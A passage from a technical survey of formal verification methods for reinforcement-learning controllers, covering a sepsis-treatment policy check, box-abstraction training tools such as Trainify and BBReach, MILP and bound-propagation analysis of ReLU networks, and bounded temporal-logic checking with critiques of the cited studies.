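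The second method, permutation importance, leaves the network unchanged. It shuffles the values of one feature among the observations and records how much the policy's choices change. Gross ranked the features in each state separately, and the previous fluid dose came first in 93.4% of the states. He then labelled these states and found that a run reaches at least one with probability 1. This result adds little, because a run could hardly miss states that make up 93.4% of the model. The query P=?[imp_input_4hourly U (survived ∨ died)], with the initial state exempted as before, would show for how many patients the previous fluid dose ranks first in every state from admission to the end.

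Gross suspects that the network has learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a rule could fail wherever past doses and the patient's condition are less closely linked than in this model. He states this cautiously in one place but elsewhere concludes that the policy relies "almost entirely" on earlier doses. The rankings do not support the stronger claim, because they identify the top feature without measuring how much the other 46 matter.

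The model's construction suggests another explanation. The network's inputs are the average values of a cluster, so "input_4hourly" is the typical fluid dose of the patients in that cluster, which may differ from the dose the policy has just given. Doctors probably often continue a similar dose, and the model simulates only doses they gave regularly. The feature would then indicate which doses are available in a state, and any policy that chooses well would have to follow it to some extent.

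The timing of the windows could strengthen this link. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which each step takes both its state and its action from the same four-hour interval, using the measurements as the state and the treatments as the action. In Sun and Tang's own experiments, the action covers the window after the measurements. If ICU-Sepsis follows the usual setup, its fluid feature may partly record the dose that the policy is supposed to choose.

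### What the optimal survival figure shows

The network was given the correct answer for every state during cloning, and the shield supplied correct answers during reinforcement learning. The network's 0.8751 therefore shows that it can reproduce a known optimal policy from the 47 features, but not that reinforcement learning can find such a policy. When Choudhary and colleagues ran PPO without known answers, using a table instead of a network, it reached 0.86 after about 387,000 simulated patients. Their other four algorithms ended between 0.79 and 0.86.

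Checking the network without the shield was still worthwhile, because a shield that corrects every mistake during training also hides how many mistakes the network would make by itself.

Storm's optimal policy would have been enough to treat the simulated patients. Gross argues for training a network anyway because it can respond to feature values it has never seen, and because Storm may be unable to compute an optimal policy for larger models. The study tests neither advantage, because it checks the network on the same states it was trained on. If Storm can't compute an optimal policy for a larger model, the shield would also lack the list of optimal doses it needs. Gross suggests training on a smaller model and checking the policy on the larger one.

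The optimum depends on how many recorded cases of a dose are required before the model includes it. With a threshold of 5 instead of 20, Choudhary and colleagues found that the best policy saves 96% of patients in the model, while 77% survived in the records. They think policies in that version rely on rare doses that happened to go well. A threshold of 20 reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because optimization still selects doses whose estimated results are too good by luck. Although 0.8751 is exact for the model, it is therefore probably too high for real patients.

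### Limits of the study

Gross says that medical interpretation is outside his expertise and that the results should not guide treatment. Choudhary and colleagues say the same of the benchmark. Clustering discards differences between patients in the same state, and treatment standards may have changed since 2012. COOL-MC also requires a finite set of actions and a memoryless policy, so a treatment rule that depends on the patient's history would need a larger model.

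Each action gives the total fluid and the vasopressor level for a whole four-hour window, so a formula cannot require fluids before vasopressors within that window or detect that blood pressure fell and recovered between two states. Sun and Tang compared policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and those with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall in one of their two training setups.

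Fixed time steps can also cause an evaluation to miss a weakness in a policy. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports a simulated trial in which policies trained on regular windows adapted poorly when the time between decisions varied. Testing them on data cut into similar windows did not reveal the problem. A model checker that works on four-hour states would also miss it, since every run it examines has a decision exactly every four hours.

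## Continuous states and training on abstract states

To build an induced chain, a program computes the policy's action in every reachable state. It cannot finish if a state consists of real numbers, such as a position and a speed. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of mountain car, a standard test in which a car has to climb from a valley to the hilltop on its right. The engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Its position p ranges from −1.2 to 0.6 and its velocity v from −0.07 to 0.07.

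Rounding p and v to six decimal places still leaves about 250 billion states. Visiting them all would take a century at about 80 states per second, the speed at which Gross and co-authors explored James Bond. Rounding also changes the system, because the car's next state is rarely a rounded number.

### Boxes of states

The usual solution is to group states into boxes. A box consists of one interval for each quantity, for example positions from 0 to 0.2 with velocities from 0 to 0.02. The model checker treats each box as a single state, called an abstract state, and finitely many boxes cover the whole range. The model has a transition from box B to box B′ if at least one real state in B has its next state in B′.

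This model includes every real run, because the boxes that a real run passes through always form a run of the model. But it also contains runs that no car can perform, because it doesn't record where in a box the car is. The car's equations show how this happens:

- next position = p + v
- next velocity = v + a − 0.0025 cos(3p)

Here a is the engine's push, and the last term is gravity's pull along the slope. Suppose the controller chooses a = 0.001 throughout the example box. Gravity is stronger than the engine there, so the velocity falls by at least 0.00106 per step, and the car leaves the box after at most 19 steps. However, a car at position 0.1 with velocity 0.01 is still in the box one step later, so the box has a transition to itself, and in the model the car can stay there forever.

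### Why "all futures" carries over and "some future" does not

A check of the box model is useful only if its result also holds for the real system. For universal CTL, a positive result does, provided that the model meets two conditions:

- If a real state in B has its next state in B′, the model has a transition from B to B′. Extra transitions are allowed.
- A fact counts as true in a box only if it is true in every state of the box, and its negation counts as true only if the fact is false in every state.

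Under these conditions, a universal formula that holds in a box holds in every real state of that box. One can prove this by starting with the smallest parts of a formula and working outwards:

1. For facts and negated facts, the claim is the second condition.
2. If the claim is true for f and g, it is also true for "f and g" and "f or g".
3. Suppose AX f holds in B, so f holds in every box that B leads to. The next state of any real state in B lies in one of those boxes, so f holds there too.
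4. Suppose A[f U g] holds in B. Take any real run that starts in B and list the boxes it passes through. This list is a run of the model, so g holds in one of its boxes and f holds in all the earlier ones. By the claim for f and g, the same is true of the real states at those positions.

AF is a special case of the until, and the argument for AG is the same as in step 4.

The proof fails for E because the run that makes an E formula true in the model may be impossible for the car. For example, "some run stays in the example box forever" is true in the model but false for the car. Negating a larger formula causes the same problem, since ¬AF g means that on some run g never holds. Universal CTL therefore allows negation only on facts.

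A universal formula that fails in the model may still hold in the real system. For example, AF(p > 0.45), which requires the car to reach the hilltop on every run, fails in any model where the car can enter the example box, because the model includes a run that stays in the box forever, which the real car cannot do.

Jin and colleagues chose universal CTL (which they abbreviate "ACTL", like the unrelated action-based logic) because its results carry over from the abstract model to the real system and because a failed check returns boxes to work on. They lose little by this restriction because they assume that the policy and the car's equations involve no randomness. Every real state therefore has exactly one future, so "all futures" and "some future" mean the same thing. All the branching in their model comes from the information lost by grouping states. If chance did affect the car, the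 modeller could add a transition for each possible outcome, and the proof would still work.

### What action names require

Action-based formulas require a stronger version of the first condition. If a real step from box B to box B′ is named "brake", the model must have a transition from B to B′ with the same name. The model must also preserve whether each step is silent or visible. Every real run then has a counterpart in the model with the same names in the same order.

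The delivery cart's requirement, AG [see] ¬E[true {¬brake} U {drive} true], therefore holds for the real cart if it holds in a box model. The negation before the E makes it a claim about all runs. "An arrival always remains possible" can hold in a box model but fail for the real cart, because it requires a run to exist.

An ordinary network may brake in one part of a box and drive in another, so the box needs transitions labelled with both actions. If the modeller uses the network's action at the centre for the whole box, the model may lack a real drive step, and the checker may approve a cart that drives at people. Finding every action that occurs in a box requires computing bounds through the network, which can take a lot of computation. If the network acts the same way throughout each box, one action name per box is enough, and a label such as "brake" again applies to the whole box.

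### A network that reads boxes

Trainify trains networks that have this property by design. It works in a loop:

1. Divide the range of each quantity evenly into intervals, which gives a grid of boxes.
2. Train the network with a standard algorithm, but give it the bounds of the current box instead of the exact state. For mountain car, it receives four numbers instead of two.
3. Starting from the initial box, ask the network for its action, compute which boxes the car can reach in one step, and repeat for each new box.
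4. Check the formulas on the resulting model.
5. If a formula fails, split the boxes where it fails and return to step 2.

Two states in the same box give the network identical inputs, so it chooses the same action in both. During training, the car still moves according to its exact state. The deployed controller has to look up the box in the same way, because the guarantee covers the network together with this lookup.

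For step 3, Trainify computes the smallest and largest value that each quantity can have after one step from the box. These are optimisation problems over the box, and since the action is constant, the network does not appear in them. In the example box, with the action 0.001, one can solve them by hand:

- The next position lies between 0 + 0 = 0 and 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22.
- The lowest next velocity occurs at p = 0 and v = 0 and is 0.001 − 0.0025 = −0.0015.
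- The highest occurs at p = 0.2 and v = 0.02 and is 0.021 − 0.0025 cos(0.6), or about 0.0189.

Every box that overlaps this rectangle becomes a successor. The rectangle contains some states that the car cannot reach, such as position 0.22 with velocity −0.0015. Only a car that starts at position 0.2 with velocity 0.02 gets to 0.22, and its next velocity is 0.0189. Such states add more runs that the car cannot produce, but they do not invalidate the proof.

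Jin and colleagues work through the same example but print a velocity interval from −0.0035 to 0.0165, which fits an action of −0.001 at position 0. For the stated action, the printed interval leaves out real successors, including the one with velocity 0.0189. This is dangerous because a model that lacks real transitions can hide a real violation. The overlap test printed with the example checks only whether an edge of a box lies inside the interval, so it also misses any box that contains the whole interval.

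These may be slips in the text that do not affect the program, which uses a spatial index that can find all overlapping boxes. But the program's guarantee depends on correct bounds, which are computed with SciPy, a general-purpose numerical library. Many of SciPy's optimisers can stop at a local optimum, and Jin and colleagues do not explain how they rule this out.

They also do not say how they label a box that straddles a threshold, such as one with positions from 0.4 to 0.5 when the formula contains p > 0.45. Aligning the grid with the thresholds would avoid the problem.

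### Splitting boxes after a failed check

The loop adapts counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established method for checking large systems. That method first tests whether a counterexample is real. If it is, the system is faulty, and if not, the model is too coarse and needs smaller boxes. Trainify skips this test and splits the box whether or not the counterexample is real. Jin and colleagues explain that a real counterexample needs a real starting state, while their model identifies only the box that contains it.

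Skipping the test is more reasonable here than for a finished system. After a split, the checker has a more precise model and the network receives more precise input, so further training may fix a real fault as well as an apparent one. However, skipping the test adds rounds of training and checking, and the engineer never learns whether the controller was at fault. Jin and colleagues say that the extra splits improve the controller's performance, but they do not test this separately.

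Halving a box in every dimension would produce 2ⁿ smaller boxes for n quantities. Trainify therefore splits only the quantities that the formula mentions. Mountain car has two formulas:

- AF(p > 0.45): the car always reaches the hilltop eventually.
- AG(|p − 0.2| < 0.05 → v > 0.02): whenever the car is within 0.05 of position 0.2, its velocity is above 0.02.

If the hilltop formula fails in the example box, Trainify splits the box into positions from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2, both with the original velocities. For the speed requirement, which involves both position and velocity, it would produce four boxes.

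Splitting only the position does not always help. In the example box, each half still has a transition to itself, however narrow the position intervals become, because each includes cars that are standing still or moving slowly. With the action 0.001, this transition disappears only if the velocity intervals are narrower than about 0.001, so that every step takes the car into a lower interval. The check can therefore succeed only if the starting grid is fine enough or retraining changes what the car does. Jin and colleagues do not prove that their loop always ends.

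For systems with many quantities, Jin and colleagues propose simplifying further by merging all boxes that agree on the quantities in the formula. Their soundness theorem covers this merging, but they omit the proof as straightforward. The step from the real system to the boxes relies on the same argument. For the hilltop formula, merging would discard the velocity. In the usual version of the task, the car starts at rest, so its position doesn't change in the first step. The merged model would then let it stay at the start forever, and the formula would fail at once. They presumably checked this formula without merging.

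The speed requirement is stricter than their description of it as a minimum speed. Since v is negative when the car moves left, a car that rolls back quickly past position 0.2 violates it, but a car that never leaves the valley satisfies it.

### Results on six control tasks

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on mountain car, a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, two small nonlinear systems called B1 and B2, and Tora, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks of the same sizes and checked them with Verisig 2.0, which computes bounds through the network. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is for a smaller network and the second for a larger one.

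| Task and requirement | Trainify: seconds per check | Ordinary network with Verisig 2.0: seconds | Ordinary network: violations in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car reaches the hilltop | 26.8 / 29.1 | 45.5 / 3,709 | 0 / 0 |
| Mountain car is fast enough near 0.2 | 5.9 / 7.1 | not supported | 0 / 0 |
| Pendulum's angle stays within range | 1.2 | not supported | 0 |
| Pole stays up for n steps | 3,266 | not supported | 12 |
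| B1 reaches its target | 89 / 66 | 4.6 / 28.2 | 0 / 0 |
| B1 stays in the safe region | 5.3 / 3.8 | 4.6 / 28.2 | 0 / 0 |
| B2 reaches its target | 1.2 / 1.3 | no verdict (4.8 / 55.3) | 27 / 23 |
| B2 stays safe until it reaches its target | 1.3 / 1.7 | not supported | 0 / 0 |
| Tora stays within range for n steps | 1,132 / 1,242 | 1,271 / 6,829 | 0 / 0 |

All 16 combinations of task, network and requirement passed with Trainify, and simulation found no violations. With the ordinary networks, Verisig verified only 8 of the 16. It did not support the requirement in six of the other eight cases, so these counts overstate Trainify's advantage. In the remaining two, Verisig could not determine whether B2 always reaches its target, and simulation showed that it does not.

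The violations are stronger evidence for training with checks in the loop. The ordinary networks violated their requirements in three cases, two on B2 and one with the pole, while the Trainify networks passed in all three. In the other five cases that Verisig did not verify, nobody knows whether the ordinary network meets its requirement.

A perfect score is also partly a result of the method, since Trainify keeps training until the check succeeds. Its training times differ between requirements for the same task, which suggests that Jin and colleagues trained a separate network for each requirement. If so, the results do not show that a single mountain-car network satisfies both formulas.

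Keeping the network out of the calculation makes the running time less dependent on the network's size. When the mountain-car network grew from 16 to 200 neurons in each of its two layers, Verisig needed about 80 times as long, while Trainify's time hardly changed. But Trainify's times are averages for one round of the loop, and Jin and colleagues do not report the number of rounds, so one cannot compare the total times.

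Taking boxes instead of exact states as input had little effect on the rewards. Trainify's networks scored higher than the ordinary ones in four of ten comparisons, the same in four and lower in two. In mountain car, where each step subtracts one point, they averaged −112 and −110, compared with −116 and −111. Both lower scores were on B2, at −29 and −27 compared with −26 and −24.

When Jin and colleagues added random noise to the states, the Trainify networks lost reward more slowly within a moderate range of noise. A small error often leaves the state in the same box, so the action doesn't change. But the formal guarantee assumes exact measurements, and near the edge of a box a tiny error can change the action.

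### An outside test

In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) trained Trainify networks on the same six tasks, with a different set of requirements, and compared them with networks from their own tool, Reintrainer. The Trainify networks passed on the pendulum, B1 and B2 but failed on mountain car, the pole and Tora, as did ordinary networks. Reintrainer's networks passed on all six.

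Several of these requirements concern the controller's action. For example, a car moving right at high speed through the bottom of the valley must not accelerate to the left. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to Trainify having no mechanism to prevent unwanted actions. However, their mountain-car requirement covers every state in a region, including states that the car may never reach. An AG formula covers only reachable states, so a Trainify network could violate the requirement over the whole region and still satisfy the corresponding AG formula.

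The Tora result is harder to explain, because the requirement is almost the same as the one Jin and colleagues verified. Both require two of the system's quantities to stay within 1.5 of zero, assuming the range "1.50 to 1.50" in Yang and colleagues' table is missing a minus sign. Jin and colleagues limited their version to n steps, without giving n, and Yang and colleagues trained new networks. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

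The reported rewards also conflict. On the pendulum, Yang and colleagues measured an average reward of −329 for Trainify with its original settings and −143 for ordinary training, while Jin and colleagues had reported −131 and −133. Yang and colleagues stand to benefit from a poor result for Trainify, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the claim that training on boxes does not reduce performance.

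### Later versions of the idea

Some of the Trainify researchers developed the approach further in a tool called BBReach. In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) put the conversion from states to boxes into an extra layer of the network, so training algorithms need no other changes. BBReach keeps the grid uniform, so it needs no index of unequal boxes, but it no longer splits boxes after a failed check.

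BBReach tracks the system in continuous time, including between decisions. To limit the number of boxes, it merges neighbouring ones into a larger box, which adds a few more states that the system cannot reach. It checks requirements of a fixed form rather than universal CTL: the system must reach a goal region within a limited number of steps without entering an unsafe region first.

Tian and colleagues tested four networks on each of seven tasks with two to six quantities. BBReach verified all 28 cases and Polar verified 24. Verisig 2.0 verified 11 of the 14 cases it could accept, as it cannot handle the type of neuron in the other half of the networks. As in the Trainify study, BBReach checked its own kind of network while the other tools checked ordinary ones.

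BBReach's running time again depended little on the size of the network. On the task with six quantities, it needed about 15 seconds for both a small and a large network with the same type of neuron, while Polar's time rose from 84 to 677 seconds. The largest reported speedups over Polar, up to 182 times, were measured with BBReach on 20 processor cores and Polar on one. When both ran on one core, Polar was faster for some small networks.

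Adding quantities remains a problem for any method based on boxes. A grid with 100 intervals per quantity has 10,000 boxes for two quantities and a trillion for six. BBReach examines only the boxes that the system can reach, but Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their number can still grow exponentially. They suggest using larger boxes and having the controller follow a simple linear rule within each box instead of taking one constant action.

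*Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-Wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (2023) starts with a controller made of linear policies that are easy to verify, and adjusts them through training. Tian and colleagues report that verification was up to 438 times faster than for ordinary networks, and they verified a system with 12 quantities.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) uses counterexamples without splitting boxes. A verifier searches for states that violate the safety conditions. The training program adds several points near each such state to its data and continues until the verifier finds no more violations. The added points are meant to correct the controller's behaviour throughout the neighbourhood of each state.

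By July 2026, most tools still examined single decisions. In Marzari and colleagues' survey of verification methods, only three entries cover more than one step, and Trainify and BBReach are not among them. The survey describes a difficulty that box models also have. As the number of steps grows, the approximations include more and more states that cannot occur, and splitting regions to make the approximations more precise takes more computation.

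## Analysing the neural network itself

Trainify and BBReach make checking easier by training networks that take boxes as input. Most controllers, however, are ordinary networks that take exact numbers. To check one over a continuous range of inputs, an engineer has to analyse the network's arithmetic.

Analysing the network alone is enough to check a temporal requirement that restricts each decision separately, such as "never drive while a person is within two metres". With chosen-action labels, this requirement is AG(near → ¬drive), where "near" is true whenever a person is within two metres. If no input in the region corresponding to "near" makes the network pick "drive", then near → ¬drive is true in every state, reachable or not. The engineer needs no model of the surroundings, and the result still holds if the cart later carries a heavier load or moves to a busier building. But the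 result covers only what the network receives, so if the camera misses a person, the input lies outside the region and the cart may drive.

The converse fails. Suppose the network picks "drive" when a person is within two metres and the cart is moving faster than 3 metres per second, but the cart always slows to walking pace long before it gets that close. The network then picks "drive" for some inputs in the region, yet AG(near → ¬drive) holds because those inputs never occur. The engineer could exclude them from the region, but would first have to prove that they never occur, which still requires a model of the surroundings.

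### Exact solving

The usual definition uses a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The network violates the requirement if f(x) is in Y for at least one x in X. For the cart, X contains the inputs with a person within two metres, and Y contains the outputs in which no action scores higher than "drive". Marzari and colleagues define a violation in the same way, but their wording varies. In their worked example, Y describes the safe outputs. Under another of their definitions, a violation occurs only if all the outputs lie in Y, although one is enough when Y is the unsafe set.

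In most of the networks that researchers have checked, each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes on relu(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, show how to express this exactly with linear inequalities. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then x = relu(z) holds exactly when some δ, which must be 0 or 1, satisfies

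x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ uδ, x ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the inequalities force x = z, and when δ = 0, they force x = 0. Together with the inequalities that describe X and Y, they form a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables must be integers. A solver either finds a solution, which contains a violating input, or proves that no solution exists.

For example, suppose a network's only input is d, the distance to a person, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network scores the action "drive" as relu(d) − 0.5 and "brake" as relu(d). A violation requires "drive" to score at least as high as "brake", but relu(d) − 0.5 ≥ relu(d) is impossible, so the cart always brakes.

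Solvers work with rounded numbers, so even exact methods have a small tolerance. Gurobi, the solver that Akintunde and colleagues use, accepts a constraint as satisfied if the error is at most 0.000001. The method could therefore give the wrong verdict on a network whose two best actions score almost the same.

Engineers who only want to find faults can use falsification, which searches for a violating input. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe it as effective for finding bugs but weaker than verification, because an unsuccessful search does not prove that no violating input exists.

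### Bound propagation

Bound propagation avoids the search by computing a range for each neuron, layer by layer. In the small example, relu(d) lies between 0 and 1, so "drive" scores between −0.5 and 0.5 and "brake" between 0 and 1. These ranges overlap, so the bounds allow "drive" to score 0.5 while "brake" scores 0. No single d produces both scores, but the bounds don't record that the two scores depend on the same number.

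Splitting the input recovers some of it. With two halves, the ranges still touch. For d from 0 to 0.5, for example, "drive" scores at most 0 and "brake" at least 0, which leaves a tie possible. Four parts settle the question:

| Range of d | Score for "drive" | Score for "brake" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | −0.5 to −0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.25 to 0 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
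| 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 to 1 |

In every row, the lowest score for "brake" is 0.25 above the highest score for "drive". The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so practical tools split only where the bounds are inconclusive, which is called branch and bound.

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Symbolic methods keep each bound as a formula in the inputs instead of a number. Here d is never negative, so relu(d) is d, and the difference between the scores is d − (d − 0.5) = 0.5. In larger networks, many neurons can be positive for some inputs and negative for others. For each such neuron, the method has to replace relu with straight lines above and below it, which loses some precision.

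Bounds can also speed up exact solving. If the bounds show that a neuron's sum is never negative, the solver can treat relu(z) as z and needs no δ for that neuron. Each δ it eliminates halves the number of combinations it might have to try.

A method is sound if it never approves a network that violates the requirement, and complete if it always reaches a verdict. Bound propagation without splitting is sound but incomplete, so an inconclusive result does not mean that the network violates the requirement.

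### Why the question is hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) attributes the proof to Katz and colleagues. The proof converts 3-SAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", into a network. Each network input represents one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If s is the number of true terms in a clause, a neuron can compute 1 − relu(1 − s), which is 1 if any term is true and 0 otherwise. These values sum to n over n clauses only if every clause is true. If n is the unsafe output, a violating input is therefore a solution to the 3-SAT problem. The full proof also has to rule out inputs between 0 and 1.

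Counting the violating inputs is harder still. The same construction preserves the number of solutions, so the counting problem is #P-complete, or as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. A count also answers the yes-or-no question, since the network is safe exactly when the count is zero. For continuous inputs, tools measure the size of the unsafe region instead of counting points. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* also offers an estimate with a probabilistic guarantee. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this estimate takes a fraction of the time.

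These worst-case results do not determine how long a particular network takes to check. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on policies for balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and flying aircraft. Each check tested whether sensor noise could change a single decision. Many tools took similar times on ACAS Xu, a standard aircraft benchmark, but on the reinforcement learning tasks, methods based on bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew.

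They also compared methods that map the unsafe region. Engineers can use such a map to decide where to collect more training data or where to intervene at run time. The table shows the results for VCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend, and Dubins rejoin, an aircraft formation task.

| Method | VCAS: unsafe region found | VCAS: seconds | Dubins rejoin: unsafe region found | Dubins rejoin: seconds |
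|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 6,352 | not reported | not reported |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 12.8 | 78.7% | 656 |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.65 | 85.0% | 260 |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.3 | 90.1% | 66 |

The exact method took almost 500 times as long as PREMAP on VCAS, but the approximate methods left about a tenth of the unsafe region unmapped. That gap is acceptable for choosing training data but not for a safety claim, since the aircraft may meet a situation in the unmapped part. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe also allow a small error, at most 0.3% on these two tasks. Marzari helped to develop both, and the measurements come from his earlier work.

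### Following the controller over several steps

A cart that brakes whenever a person is within two metres can still hit someone if it is moving too fast to stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) gives the similar example of a car that is already too fast when it approaches an obstacle. Each of the car's states may be safe until the collision, but after some point no action can prevent the collision.

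Closed-loop reachability analysis therefore follows the controller and its surroundings together. It starts with a set of initial states, bounds the actions that the network can choose in that set, uses those actions to bound the next states, and repeats. Kresse and colleagues call a controller certified safe for H steps if the bounds on all the states it visits in that time, including those between decisions, contain no unsafe state. If the states at some step k + 1 all lie inside the set for step k, the certificate also covers all later steps, because the system can never leave that set. If the bounds include an unsafe state, the controller may still be safe.

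The main difficulty is that the bounds can widen with every step. Suppose a cart is d metres from a stop line, with d between 0 and 1, and its network always moves it forward by half the remaining distance. The true distance halves at each step. Interval bounds treat the distance and the move as independent, so after one step they run from 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 to 1 − 0 = 1. The interval grows by half at each step. After ten steps, it is about 58 metres wide and includes positions far beyond the line, although the real cart is within a millimetre of it.

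Splitting the starting interval into 58 parts would keep each final interval about a metre wide, but each further step would multiply the number of parts needed by 1.5. Symbolic bounds avoid the problem here because they simplify d − d/2 to d/2. With ReLU neurons and nonlinear equations of motion, symbolic bounds also lose some precision at each step, and the errors accumulate.

### Bounded CTL for neural agents

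An exact solver avoids this problem because it can handle several steps in one MILP. Akintunde and colleagues use this to check properties written in a version of CTL with time limits. Their controller is a memoryless ReLU network, or several combined by simple rules. For each action, the environment has at most b possible next states, each given by a piecewise-linear function. The starting states can form a continuous range.

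The basic formulas are AXᵏ φ, "on every run, φ holds after k steps", and EXᵏ φ, "on some run, φ holds after k steps". They can be combined into limited versions of the other operators. For example, AGᵏ safe stands for AX¹ safe ∧ … ∧ AXᵏ safe. Facts are linear inequalities about the state, such as "the altitude difference is above 100 feet". Formulas cannot name actions, but a modeller can store the last action in the state, as Akintunde and colleagues do in their model of the collision avoidance system VerticalCAS. The action-based requirement that the system never follows advice to climb immediately with advice to descend, AG [climb] [descend] false, could become AGᵏ(climb → AX ¬descend), with "climb" and "descend" as facts about the last advice. Akintunde and colleagues did not check this requirement.

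They checked whether a pilot who follows the advice stays at least 100 feet above or below another aircraft. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above the other one and is descending towards it, 25 seconds before the two lose horizontal separation. The system gives new advice every second. If the pilot has to change speed to follow it, the model allows three possible accelerations.

At a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the requirement held for all ten steps. At 22.5, the solver found a run that brings the aircraft within 98 feet after three seconds, although the system advises climbing throughout. The requirement is stricter than avoiding a near collision, because this run violates it with 22 seconds still left, and a near collision would also require a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet. It is weaker in that it covers only three accelerations, while a real pilot could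 choose any in a continuous range.

Checking step ten took less than three seconds for seven of the twelve descent rates. It took up to half an hour near the boundary between safe and unsafe starting conditions, and one case exceeded the one-hour limit.

The second test was a 3 × 3 version of Frozen Lake with two holes. The solver proved that the network avoids the holes for ten steps however the agent slides. Solving one MILP that covered all the possible runs took 58 minutes for eight steps and more than an hour for nine. Solving a separate program for each run took under two minutes for ten steps. On VerticalCAS, a single program was usually faster, since the bounds on its variables stayed tight.

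The network also failed a requirement on Frozen Lake to reach the goal at a given step on every run. This failure is probably weak evidence of how well it was trained. If the agent stays in place when it slides into the edge, an unlucky slide can keep it in the starting corner whatever action it chooses, so no policy could satisfy the requirement.

### Why time limits and "some future" matter

When a property has no time limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it holds. Akintunde and colleagues prove this for AF, "every run eventually reaches φ", even when the surroundings are deterministic. Their proof builds a controller and surroundings that simulate any computer program. Two real numbers store the program's memory in their decimal digits. If one of them is 0.121, multiplying it by 10 gives 1.21. The whole part, 1, is the first digit, and subtracting it leaves 0.21. A small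 ReLU network can compute the whole part, so each step of the controller carries out one step of the program. An algorithm that could always decide whether the system eventually reaches a certain state could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

The proof relies on numbers with unlimited digits. A simulation that uses ordinary computer numbers has finitely many states, so the question is decidable in principle, but there are far too many states to examine.

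With a time limit, the difficulty of checking a property depends on its path quantifier. To refute AGᵏ safe, the solver has to find one starting state and one run from it that reaches an unsafe state within the limit. Verifying AGᵏ safe is coNP-complete, so in theory it is no harder than proving that a network has no violating input for a single decision.

A formula with E is harder to check. "From every starting state, some run reaches the goal within ten steps" is false only if all the runs from at least one starting state miss the goal. With three possible next states per step, the program therefore has to describe 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs at once. For formulas that mix A and E, Akintunde and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-hard (PSPACE is widely believed to contain harder problems than NP) and can be solved in coNEXPTIME, which allows for programs of exponential size.

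Like box models, approximate bounds usually cannot prove a formula with E, because a run they allow may not exist in the real system.

### Partial methods for unlimited time

A method can still solve many individual cases of an undecidable problem. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) combines three methods for checking LTL requirements.

| Method | "Always φ" | "Eventually φ" |
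|---|---|---|
| follow all runs for k steps | can refute | can prove |
| search for a run that loops without reaching φ | no use | can refute |
| find a set of states that contains all the starting states and that no step leaves | can prove | can refute |

Any of these methods may end without a verdict. The search for loops requires exact solving, since approximate sets could overlap even when no real run returns to an earlier state. The set in the last row is called an inductive invariant. If φ holds throughout it, φ always holds, and if φ holds nowhere in it, the system never reaches a state where φ holds. An engineer can use an inductive invariant without knowing how long the system will run, but finding a suitable set is often difficult.

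Hosseini and colleagues used invariants to check whether three networks keep a pole balanced on a cart forever. A network with two layers of 16 neurons met all four angle limits they tried, and each check took less than 12 seconds. A network with a single layer of 16 neurons failed all four checks within three seconds. For a network with a single layer of 32 neurons, one check took over two hours and two reached the 10,000-second time limit. As printed, the requirement limits the pole's angle in only one direction, so a pole that fell the other way would satisfy it. Unless this is a misprint, the results do not prove that the pole stays up.

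### Memory, attention and several agents

The three networks in that experiment are recurrent, meaning they carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one decision to the next. A recurrent controller can therefore respond to something that is no longer in its input, such as a person who has stepped behind a shelf. Because its decisions depend on the hidden state as well as the current input, checking "never drive when a person is near" requires knowing which hidden states can occur.

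Bounds on the hidden state can widen in the same way as bounds on the surroundings. In an example by Hosseini and colleagues, a network receives x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and updates its memory z, which starts at 0, by

new z = relu(relu(x₂ − x₁) − relu(x₁ + x₂) + old z)

The subtracted term is never smaller than the added term, so z is always 0. Interval analysis bounds the two terms separately. The added term can be as large as 1 and the subtracted term as small as 0, so the upper bound on z rises to 1, then 2, then 3. These bounds prove z ≤ 2 at step 2 but leave it undecided at step 3. An exact solver proves it at both steps.

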